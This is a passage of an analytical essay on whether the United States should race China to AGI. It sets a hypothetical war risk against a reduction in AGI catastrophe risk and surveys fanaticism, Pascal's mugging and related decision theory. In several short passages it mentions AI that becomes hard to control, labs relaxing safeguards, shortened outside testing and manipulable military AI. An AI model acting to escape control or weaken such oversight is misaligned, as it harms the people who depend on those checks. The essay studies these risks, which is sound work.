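The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, although a lasting lead, if used well, would halve it to 5 percent. The worked example in the next section assumes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

Modest disagreements about the steps compound. Doubling each of the first three figures would give an effect of 0.8 of a point, while halving them would give just over 0.01, a 64-fold difference between people who agree about how dangerous AGI is. By contrast, if the initial danger were 20 percent and the lead still halved it, the effect would only double, to 0.2 of a point.

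This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it covers only one route to safety. A lead might also keep a worse government from building AGI first, even if the United States used none of it to improve safety, and that benefit needs a separate calculation. The calculation may also be too optimistic. Barnett and Scher list seven things an American project would have to get right, including keeping the technology away from terrorists, turning better AI into a decisive advantage and preventing a seizure of power at home.

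The calculation also leaves out what happens when the policy fails. With these figures, the first three steps all succeed only 2 percent of the time. In the other 98 percent, the United States has hurried and gained no safety from it. If hurrying raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in those cases, it would cancel almost the whole benefit, and at 0.2 points the policy would make a catastrophe more likely overall.

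Saeri and colleagues also asked experts about much broader measures, in a future where governments and companies adopt "pragmatic mitigations". The experts' average estimate of the chance that competition between AI developers would cause a catastrophe was 16.6 percent without these measures and between 5 and 10 percent with them, a fall of roughly 7 to 12 points. But that is the estimated effect of a whole programme, and it uses the study's low threshold for catastrophe.

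LEAP's forecasts for 2100 put the chance of catastrophe 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If the speed itself accounts for the difference, a policy that made rapid progress one percentage point less likely would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.08 of a point, close to the result of the invented chain. But the experts may have imagined that progress would be slow because AGI was hard to build. In that case, a government that held back while its rivals could easily go ahead would not get the same protection.

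### Whether a lead makes AGI safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing rests partly on the hope that the United States would use some of its lead to pause and work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but describe another argument for it. Safety researchers may need advanced AI systems to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development could also slow safety research.

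They answer that racing leaves less time for that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Legislation, public debate and agreements with Beijing also take time, and better AI can speed them up only a little. Tests for dangerous behaviour are much less useful if a developer would fall too far behind by stopping when a system fails them.

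The disagreement is partly about when time is most valuable for safety. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2036 without a race, but with one the United States could build it in 2032 and China in 2034. By racing, the United States gives up four years of preparation and gains up to two years to pause and study nearly finished systems. If it uses both years, racing improves safety only if each of them is worth more than two of the years it gave up.

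The United States might not pause at all. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. He also found that outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model before its release, when they had once sometimes had months. Aschenbrenner could reply that close competition causes these problems and that a larger lead would ease them. But the United States would have to compete hard to get that lead, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about safety to use it for that purpose.

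The fear that American racing would provoke China makes most sense if the two countries are not already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many of their best models for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which suggests it has not been racing consistently.

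Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma to reflect these doubts. If both states race, each now gets 1 instead of 2. A state that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, the same as if both held back, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. Racing is therefore at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does, so their case against racing depends on their further claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself.

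A state that wins the race may still be unable to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require AI many generations ahead of a rival's, and such a gap would be hard to keep. They report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third level on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, well short of what would stop a determined attack by a major state. A rival could steal the leading model, or train its own on that model's outputs. If a lead could not bring dominance, the case for racing would be weaker, both because winning would achieve less and because a Chinese lead would be less dangerous.

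The argument is weaker if AI improves itself very quickly, since a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this rapid improvement to also make AI harder to control. Racing may therefore be most likely to bring dominance under the same conditions that make the winner most likely to lose control of its AI.

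## What expected value says, and what it leaves out

Suppose a government is considering an AGI policy, perhaps a crash programme to build AGI first, backed by strict chip controls. The policy would raise the chance of a war over Taiwan by 3 percentage points, and the war would kill 200,000 people. It would also lower the chance of an AGI catastrophe by 0.1 of a percentage point, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The example is invented, but its war deaths and its fall in AGI risk match figures in the two previous sections.

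The expected cost is

0.03 × 200,000 = 6,000 deaths,

and the expected benefit is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 deaths averted.

The policy averts about 1,333 expected deaths for every one it causes. It would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 6,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 7.5 in 10 million. Even if its supporters overestimate its effect on AGI risk a thousandfold, it would still avert more expected deaths than it causes.

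Expected value averages over possible outcomes, so it doesn't show how likely each one is. If a thousand separate worlds adopted the policy, about 30 would suffer a war they would otherwise have avoided, with 6 million deaths in all, and one would escape extinction. But a government acts in only one world. There, the policy would most likely do neither, and it would be about 30 times as likely to cause a war as to prevent extinction.

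The figure of 6,000 also assumes that the war stays conventional. Suppose that one such war in twenty goes nuclear and kills 100 million people. The average war then kills

0.95 × 200,000 + 0.05 × 100,000,000 = 5.19 million people,

and a 3-point rise in the chance of war costs about 156,000 expected deaths. The policy now has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 51,000 to break even. That is a much harder test, 26 times harder than before, but the assumed reduction of 1 in 1,000 still passes it easily.

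These estimates count only people alive today, so the case for accepting a war risk doesn't depend on giving great weight to unborn generations, though critics sometimes assume it does. The present population is 40,000 times larger than the death toll of the conventional war. Even if the AGI catastrophe killed 800 million people instead of everyone, the policy would avert 800,000 expected deaths, about five times as many as it would be expected to cause with nuclear escalation included.

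### Adding future people

Thorstad's blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, about his paper of the same name, opens with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. With today's population, the second war would kill only 80 million more people than the first. But it would also leave no survivors to rebuild civilisation, so no later generations would exist. Someone who counts those generations may think that the last 80 million deaths account for most of the loss.

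In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how large that loss could be. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might extract enough computing power from each star to perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Dividing the first rate by the second and multiplying by the number of stars gives room for 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, or about 10²⁹ for every second that colonisation is delayed. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind could be a person, he also estimated the loss for biological humans. With ten billion living around each star, it still came to more than ten trillion lives a second.

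Bostrom concluded from these numbers that lowering the risk of never colonising space matters far more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last for years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, the 0.1 point in the running example would justify waiting a million years for AGI. A government that accepts Bostrom's argument should therefore race only if racing makes a good outcome more likely, and should give almost no weight to getting the benefits of AGI sooner.

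Bostrom used a smaller number in a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", in a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Leaving out space colonisation and simulated minds, Bostrom estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ human lives. A population of a billion, each living for a century, would reach that total in a billion years. He concluded that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

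With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the running example's 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk would save ten trillion lives in expectation, against 6,000 expected deaths from war. The break-even reduction falls to 6 in 10 trillion.

The same 2013 paper also has a far larger estimate, of 10⁵² lives. Bostrom gives this estimate a 1 percent chance of being right and supposes that somebody lowers the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. A reader tried to repeat the sum in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and it does come out differently. Multiplying 10⁵⁰ expected lives by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰, which is ten billion times Bostrom's figure. An error of that size makes no practical difference to the conclusion, which is perhaps a reason to be wary of the method. The next section discusses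 whether such tiny probabilities should guide choices.

### Whether failing to create people wrongs anyone

Many people think that failing to create someone wrongs nobody, since someone who never exists can't lose anything. Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if it counts an outcome as worse only when it is worse for somebody. On such a view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who already exist, and the trillions of potential future people in Bostrom's argument don't count.

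Bostrom himself considered this view in 2003. He estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each person then alive. He thought this would be a very large disaster, but one comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority over everything else.

Counting years of life instead of deaths does not reverse the result in the running example. Averting 8 million expected deaths would save 320 million years of life if each person would otherwise have lost 40 years. Soldiers tend to be young, so suppose that each person killed in the war loses 55 years. The 6,000 expected deaths would then mean 330,000 years of life lost, and the gain would still be almost a thousand times the loss.

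A person-affecting view makes more difference if the feared catastrophe is lasting domination by one state. Bostrom points out that any act with large effects on the future also changes which people will be born, for instance because different sperm fertilise different eggs. The subjects of a world dictatorship in 2200 would mostly be people who would never have existed if the dictatorship had not come to power. If their lives were worth living at all, the dictatorship would not have made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone with this view who supports the policy out of fear of permanent Chinese rule can therefore count the harm to people alive today, but very little of the harm to later generations. This seems to me-

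and probably to most people-hard to accept, and it counts against the view, at least in this simple form, which Bostrom says may not be the best one.

Person-affecting views can also favour haste. If advanced AI might stop ageing within a few decades, people alive today have much to gain from getting it soon, and many will die if it comes late. Bostrom therefore thinks that someone with a person-affecting view must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that existing people die of old age first. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being should always choose safety over speed. This disagreement may matter more for a choice between racing and a long halt than for the running example.

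### Discounting the future

Economists often reduce a future benefit's value by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. Suppose the war would come in 2030 and the AGI catastrophe in 2050. At 5 percent a year, the 8 million deaths averted shrink to the equivalent of about 3 million in 2030, which is still 500 times the expected deaths from the war. The catastrophe would have to come nearly 150 years after the war for the two numbers to be equal.

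Discounting reduces Bostrom's larger numbers far more. At 1 percent a year, a steady population is worth 100 times its value in a single year, however long it lasts. The 10¹⁶ lives spread over a billion years shrink to the equivalent of about a billion, fewer than are alive now. Bostrom says his conclusion could accommodate some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny in a calculation like this one.

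Discounting lives treats a death as less bad merely because it happens later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, as Bostrom notes, and it is hard to justify. A better reason to give the distant future less weight is that humanity may not survive that long.

### Later risks to survival

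Thorstad objects that preventing an extinction this century secures the whole future only if nothing else destroys humanity later. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think extinction risk is high should therefore usually place less value on reducing it, although most of them assume the opposite.

In a simple version of the running example, 8 billion people live in each century, each for a hundred years, and every later century has the same chance *r* of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries in total, including this one. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points then saves an expected 8 million lives for each of those centuries.

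| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Expected lives gained from the 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 40 million |
| 1% | 100 | 800 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 80 billion |

Even the last row is far below the ten trillion lives that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ implies. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, its average risk of extinction would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century. Anyone who uses the 10¹⁶ figure without reducing it for later dangers assumes something close to permanent safety.

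People who believe the present risk is high can avoid the objection if they think the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, and in *High risk, low reward* he describes it as a questionable empirical assumption without good support. A superintelligence under human control might support the hypothesis by helping to guard against other dangers, but it could also help people invent new weapons. A supporter of the policy would have to show that the protection would outweigh the added danger for thousands of years.

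*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that nobody can be nearly certain that the risk will stay high. If the last row of the table has a 1 percent chance and the first row has a 99 percent chance, the expected gain is about 840 million lives, nearly all of it from the last row. The arithmetic is sound, but the result again depends on a small chance of a vast benefit.

Thorstad's argument is therefore a strong argument against treating the value of survival as astronomical. It affects the running example much less, since the first row of the table still gives a benefit of 40 million lives.

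### War's own long-run effects

AGI may come within a decade, so an AGI catastrophe could happen before the war does, and a war could change the world for generations. The running example therefore doesn't fit well when it treats the war's harm as immediate and the AGI policy's benefit as long-run.

Most obviously, a war could cause nuclear winter, the loss of sunlight and harvests after cities burn, and the resulting famine could weaken governments that had no part in the war. A war would also make it much harder for China and the United States to co-operate on anything, including AI safety. Each country would be unlikely to admit the other's inspectors to its data centres, and scientists who now exchange findings might have to stop.

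War could also change how states use AI. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race will tempt states to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised not to, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a weaker state losing ground might find the idea attractive. Adversaries can manipulate today's AI systems with specially designed inputs, and commanders under pressure may trust the systems too much. Rendall and colleagues are describing a peacetime race, but in a war both sides would have even less time to decide and stronger reasons to deploy barely tested systems.

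These effects could cancel the policy's benefit. Suppose that the 0.1-point reduction in AGI risk leaves out whatever the war would do to that risk. The policy makes war 3 points more likely, so it breaks even on AGI safety if a war would raise the chance of an AGI catastrophe by

0.1 ÷ 0.03 = 3.3 percentage points,

for example from 10 percent to 13.3 percent. If the war would do more harm than that, the policy makes both disasters more likely. Counting future generations can't rescue it, because they multiply the losses on both sides equally. Bostrom's argument, which seems at first to make the war dead negligible, thus makes the war's effect on human survival the most important fact about it.

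The effect could also go the other way. A war that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories would probably delay AGI, perhaps by years, and safety researchers might use the time well. An expected-value calculation would have to count this in the war's favour, however repugnant that seems. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, and a gap of 3.3 points is small enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether the true figure is above or below it.

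### A third option

An expected value calculation ranks only the options included in it. The running example compares the policy with doing nothing, but governments could also negotiate limits on AI development or cooperate on safety, and either might lower both the risk of war and the risk from AGI.

Avoiding the war is not enough to make such an option better in expected value. The 6,000 expected war deaths are equivalent to only 0.000075 of a percentage point of AGI risk. An agreement that left the chance of war unchanged and lowered AGI risk by 0.09 of a percentage point would avert 7.2 million expected deaths, fewer than the policy's net 7,994,000. To do at least as well as the policy by this count, the agreement would have to lower AGI risk by nearly as much or more. People who would choose the agreement anyway must be giving the war deaths some weight that the calculation leaves out.

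But the policy might also make an agreement less likely. Suppose a good agreement would lower the chance of an AGI catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and racing cuts the chance of such an agreement by 10 percentage points. That loss would raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, cancelling the entire reduction that racing was supposed to achieve. Rendall and colleagues have a similar worry, and want the United States to put safety first, both alone and with China, and to avoid provoking a race.

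When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Such a protocol doesn't require either government to slow down, and it is a sensible place to start because neither wants terrorists to have powerful AI.

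The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working-level contacts because they could stop problems from escalating.

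The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI. Shared tests could help both countries notice dangerous behaviour without either revealing how it builds its models. After the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applies the rule to "any military decisions" and then to major operations. The difference could matter in the Taiwan Strait, where a minor clash between drones might start a crisis. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the agreement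 will work.

Competition has continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Xi called at the summit for AI to remain under human control and urged Washington to avoid major setbacks over Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

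So far, the talks have probably done more to reduce the danger of war than the danger from AGI. A working incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and human control over weapons could slow a crisis. But none of the announced measures limits how capable either country may make its AI, or lets either country check what the other is building. Such limits and checks may still be possible, since the two governments went from promising to talk in May to agreeing on an incident channel in September.

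## When a tiny chance of averting a vast loss should decide

If an AGI catastrophe would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives, as Bostrom once estimated, the policy in the running example would be worth its 6,000 expected war deaths even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 6 in 10 trillion. Many people who are happy to use expected value for ordinary risks would reject the policy at those odds, because letting thousands of people die for something that will almost certainly make no difference seems wrong to them.

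Philosophers call the opposite view fanaticism. On this view, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that that chance of it is better than the sure good. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also defines a version for losses, which fits AGI policy better. For any certain loss and any probability above zero, some possible loss is so large that accepting the certain loss is better than running that risk of the larger one. Small sacrifices of this kind are familiar. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. Nobody would call her a fanatic, but philosophers dispute whether the same reasoning still holds when the probability is a trillion times smaller and the loss correspondingly larger.

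### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against fanaticism is an imaginary robbery that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with in a 2007 blog post. In his version, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue between the mugger and a fictional Blaise Pascal, a philosopher who maximises expected value and measures value in happy days of life.

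The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to return the next day with many times the money if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can expect to gain 100 days on average in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

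Perhaps Pascal should have kept reasoning as he did about the money, and judged a promise a thousand times larger to be at least a thousand times less likely to be kept. The mugger would then gain nothing by promising more. This reply works because the mugger can make up any number he likes. But the 8 billion people who could die in an AGI catastrophe already exist. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives is more like the mugger's promise, because it rests on speculation about what a distant civilisation could build.

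In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. This is closer to AGI policy than a mugging that relies on magic, because the stakes are believable and only the chance of affecting them is tiny.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is difficult to simply reject fanaticism. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then offers to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². The offers continue, and each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

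| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹,⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ | below 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, since it offers ten times as much life for a slightly greater risk of death. But someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

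Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid, or non-transitive. If a ranking is timid, then in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it. If it is non-transitive, B can be better than A, and C better than B, without C being better than A.

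The proof starts with any sure good. If the ranking is not timid, some gamble with a larger prize and a slightly lower probability of winning it is better. Some further gamble is better than that one in the same way, so a finite number of steps can bring the probability down to any level above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure good, which makes the ranking reckless.

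The argument also works for losses. Suppose that 1,000 people will certainly die. A 99.9 percent chance that 10,000 die seems worse, and a 99.8 percent chance that 100,000 die seems worse again. Someone who judges every such step the same way, and ranks transitively, must accept 1,000 certain deaths to remove a tiny chance of a large enough disaster. But at the seventh step the number of deaths exceeds 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive, so the sequence can continue only if it counts people who do not yet exist. The most extreme conclusions about AGI policy therefore depend on counting future generations, unlike the basic case for the running example.

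Giving up transitivity would avoid the choice between recklessness and timidity, but a person offered all the devil's tickets at once would have no way to choose among them. Each ticket would be worse than the next, yet the last would not be better than the first.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research into an exotic form of computing. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. He admits that his intuition favours saving the life, but he distrusts intuition about small probabilities. In experiments he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. Other people saw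 no difference between an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm and one with no risk.

These are real mistakes, and a minister who treated a 0.1-point change in the risk of extinction as nothing would be making a similar one. They are weaker evidence that refusing the mugger is a mistake, because someone who wrongly ignores a 1 percent risk may still be right to ignore a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion.

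Wilkinson mainly argues that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences. One argument uses the sequence of trades that Beckstead and Thomas describe, and another is about scale. Suppose someone thinks that a one in a billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain, but that a one in a billion chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain. Then multiplying the number of lives in both options by 1,000 changes their ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. That would make sense for money, because an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have, but the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first.

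The person could instead hold that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a sure benefit, however trivial. Then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as anyone likes, such that the lower chance of saving the whole world is no better than the higher chance of curing one headache. Wilkinson thinks both results are harder to believe than fanaticism.

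His last two arguments are about events that nobody can affect. Most people would agree that a choice made today should not depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, but on some anti-fanatical views it does. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, for instance, a happier past would bring it closer to that limit and make present improvements worth less.

Other opponents of fanaticism can keep their judgments from depending on what happened in Egypt, but those judgments may still depend on how unsure they are about it. Wilkinson relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. If someone is so unsure about the past that the world's total value could be almost anything, a small sure gain would seldom lift the total past any given level, while a long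 shot at an enormous gain would do so a little more often. With the right spread of uncertainty, the long shot is at least as likely to reach every level, so it is better.

The person could spend years studying the ancient Indus Valley until no uncertainty was left. Whatever the research found, an opponent of fanaticism would then think the long shot was no better than the sure gain. So before starting, this person must prefer the long shot while knowing that any discovery would remove that preference. This seems deeply irrational to Wilkinson.

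### Why the arguments for fanaticism are unstable

Russell shows that the general principles behind the arguments from remote events are inconsistent with fanaticism. One is separability, the principle that adding the same remote events to two options does not change which is better.

In a hypothetical lottery, W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. W creates 2 happy people if this happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one person fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than either. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

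Russell then links the results with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one person and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, but X and Y together always create as many people as two copies of W. Separability therefore implies that the pair of W lotteries is better than a pair that always creates the same number of people. If all that matters is the number of happy lives, we must reject separability or stochastic dominance.

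The Indus Valley argument has a similar weakness. It seems to assume that if one option would be no better than another whatever a person learned, it is no better now. But a fanatic can construct a gamble that is better than any of its possible prizes, by making each prize so large that even a small chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. A slightly improved version of this gamble is better than the original before anyone plays. Yet once the improved version's result is known, the prize is never better than a play of the original. Fanatics must therefore reject the principle the argument relies on.

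A defender can restrict the principles, for example by applying separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The restricted versions are consistent with fanaticism and, with a few other assumptions, lead to it. But it is hard to explain why remote events should matter only to complicated gambles. Russell does not decide whether fanaticism is true, and finds every consistent position very strange.

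Fanaticism also causes trouble when the possible payoff is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future society that could either build a utopia or search for a way to produce infinite value, though it is almost sure that no such way exists. A reckless society might spend nearly everything on the search and never stop. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) observes that equally troubling cases arise with finite quantities, so better mathematics for infinite ones may not help.

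A newer argument avoids some of these difficulties by keeping to rescues. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk imagines a captain who can either save the one person on a small island for certain or try to reach four people on a larger island, with a one in three chance of success. Suppose nobody knows which of the five is on the small island. Sailing there gives each of them a 1 in 5 chance of rescue, or 3 in 15. Sailing for the large island gives each a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4 in 15. The large island is the better choice for everyone, and it should not matter who turns out to be where. With *n* people on the small island, *m* on the large one and a probability *p* of reaching it, the large island is the better choice whenever *p* × *m* is greater than *n*, however small *p* is.

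This is probably the strongest argument of the group for AGI policy, because it doesn't depend on unborn people, distant galaxies or infinite lotteries. It also appeals to people who would ignore small probabilities in their own lives, since each person gets a better chance of survival. But the captain only chooses whom to save, while a government that raises the risk of war also exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced.

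Kowalczyk also explains why a fanatic might still refuse most long shots. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people, and that the estimate could be wrong by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way. The donation could then save anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives in expectation, so a donor could not be confident that it is better than saving one person for certain. In the running example, an error of 0.2 percentage points either way would put the expected result anywhere between 24 million deaths averted and 8 million deaths caused. People can reasonably distrust such a policy even if they think small probabilities can matter.

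### Putting a limit on value

The simplest way to reject fanaticism is to hold that value has an upper limit. If 10 billion years of happy life are almost as good as any longer period, the devil's later offers add hardly anything, so it makes sense to refuse them.

Beckstead and Thomas object that such a limit requires extreme caution elsewhere. Suppose someone must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives them 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Anyone close enough to the limit should choose the first toss to avoid the extra second of misery. A limit doesn't rule out long shots either. People in a near-perfect world would have little left to gain if their history books were right about the past, so they might prefer a small benefit they receive only if the books are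 wrong to a larger one they receive if the books are right.

Blocking fanaticism about losses also requires a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible, because a further year of suffering does not seem to matter less when many others have come before it. In the running example, the limit would have to be very low. The 6,000 expected war deaths outweigh a 1 in 1,000 reduction in risk only if extinction counts as no worse than 6 million deaths. The Second World War killed several times that many people, and hardly anyone thinks human extinction would be less bad than that war. A more believable limit could stop 10¹⁶ future lives from dominating the calculation, but it would still give great weight to the deaths of everyone now alive.

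### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) defended the old idea that people may treat very small probabilities as zero. Smith argues that nobody can measure probabilities with perfect precision, so a rule that lets people ignore impossible outcomes must also let them ignore nearly impossible ones. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would let them ignore outcomes twice as likely, then three times as likely, until they could ignore everything. The version Smith prefers gives no protection against the mugger because, as Wilkinson notes, it sets the threshold below the least likely outcome whenever a choice has finitely many outcomes.

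Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but that people live only once, and not long enough for a one in a quadrillion chance to come up. Wilkinson replies that this is less persuasive in ethics, because countless people make choices that affect the world and their small chances of success add up. That reply is fair for charities with many independent projects, but it is weaker for a crash programme to build AGI, which a government can attempt only once and which may change everyone else's chances.

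Ignoring probabilities below a fixed threshold also gives different results depending on how outcomes are divided, and there is no single correct way to divide them. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether a one-half chance of ten years of happy life is one outcome or a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a probability near zero. On the second description, a person who ignored small probabilities would ignore the entire ten years. Likewise, an analyst who listed every possible cause, date and sequence of events separately could end up ignoring a 10 percent chance of an AGI catastrophe.

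They repair the idea by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. Dividing outcomes into smaller ones then makes no difference. But the threshold remains arbitrary. If it is 0.00001, a chance of 0.000011 can justify giving up any sure good, while a chance just below the threshold counts for almost nothing, however much is at stake.

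### Doing without a formula

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers should expect these theories to fail at the extremes. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he compares them with theories in physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are both very successful, but physicists have not reconciled them and do not apply both to every problem. Similarly, people can calculate expected values for ordinary choices and stop when a probability is too small, without specifying an exact cutoff.

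In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that dropping the formula doesn't remove the problem. Anyone who is disposed to accept or refuse each of the devil's trades will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they follow a theory. Schwitzgebel replies that it can be reasonable not to decide every case in advance. That is sensible for the devil's trades, which are hypothetical. A government that has to decide on an AGI policy can't put off its answer in the same way, although it can refuse to treat a calculation as final.

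Uncertainty about which view is right may bring fanaticism back. Beckstead and Thomas show that a person who gives some credence to a reckless theory, and who combines moral theories the way expected utility theory combines possible outcomes, must have reckless overall preferences. They consider this as much a problem for that way of handling moral uncertainty as an argument for recklessness. A person could avoid this result by acting only on the theory that seems most likely to be true.

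### Which probability is tiny

Defenders of AGI policies often reply that the risk is far too high to compare with Pascal's mugging. They are right about the probability of catastrophe, since even the most sceptical groups of forecasters put it far above 1 in 10 quadrillion.

But a policy may do little to reduce even a high risk. If it lowers a 10 percent risk by a trillionth of a percentage point, it is nearly useless, even though the risk itself is high. Someone worried about fanaticism should therefore ask how much the policy changes the risk.

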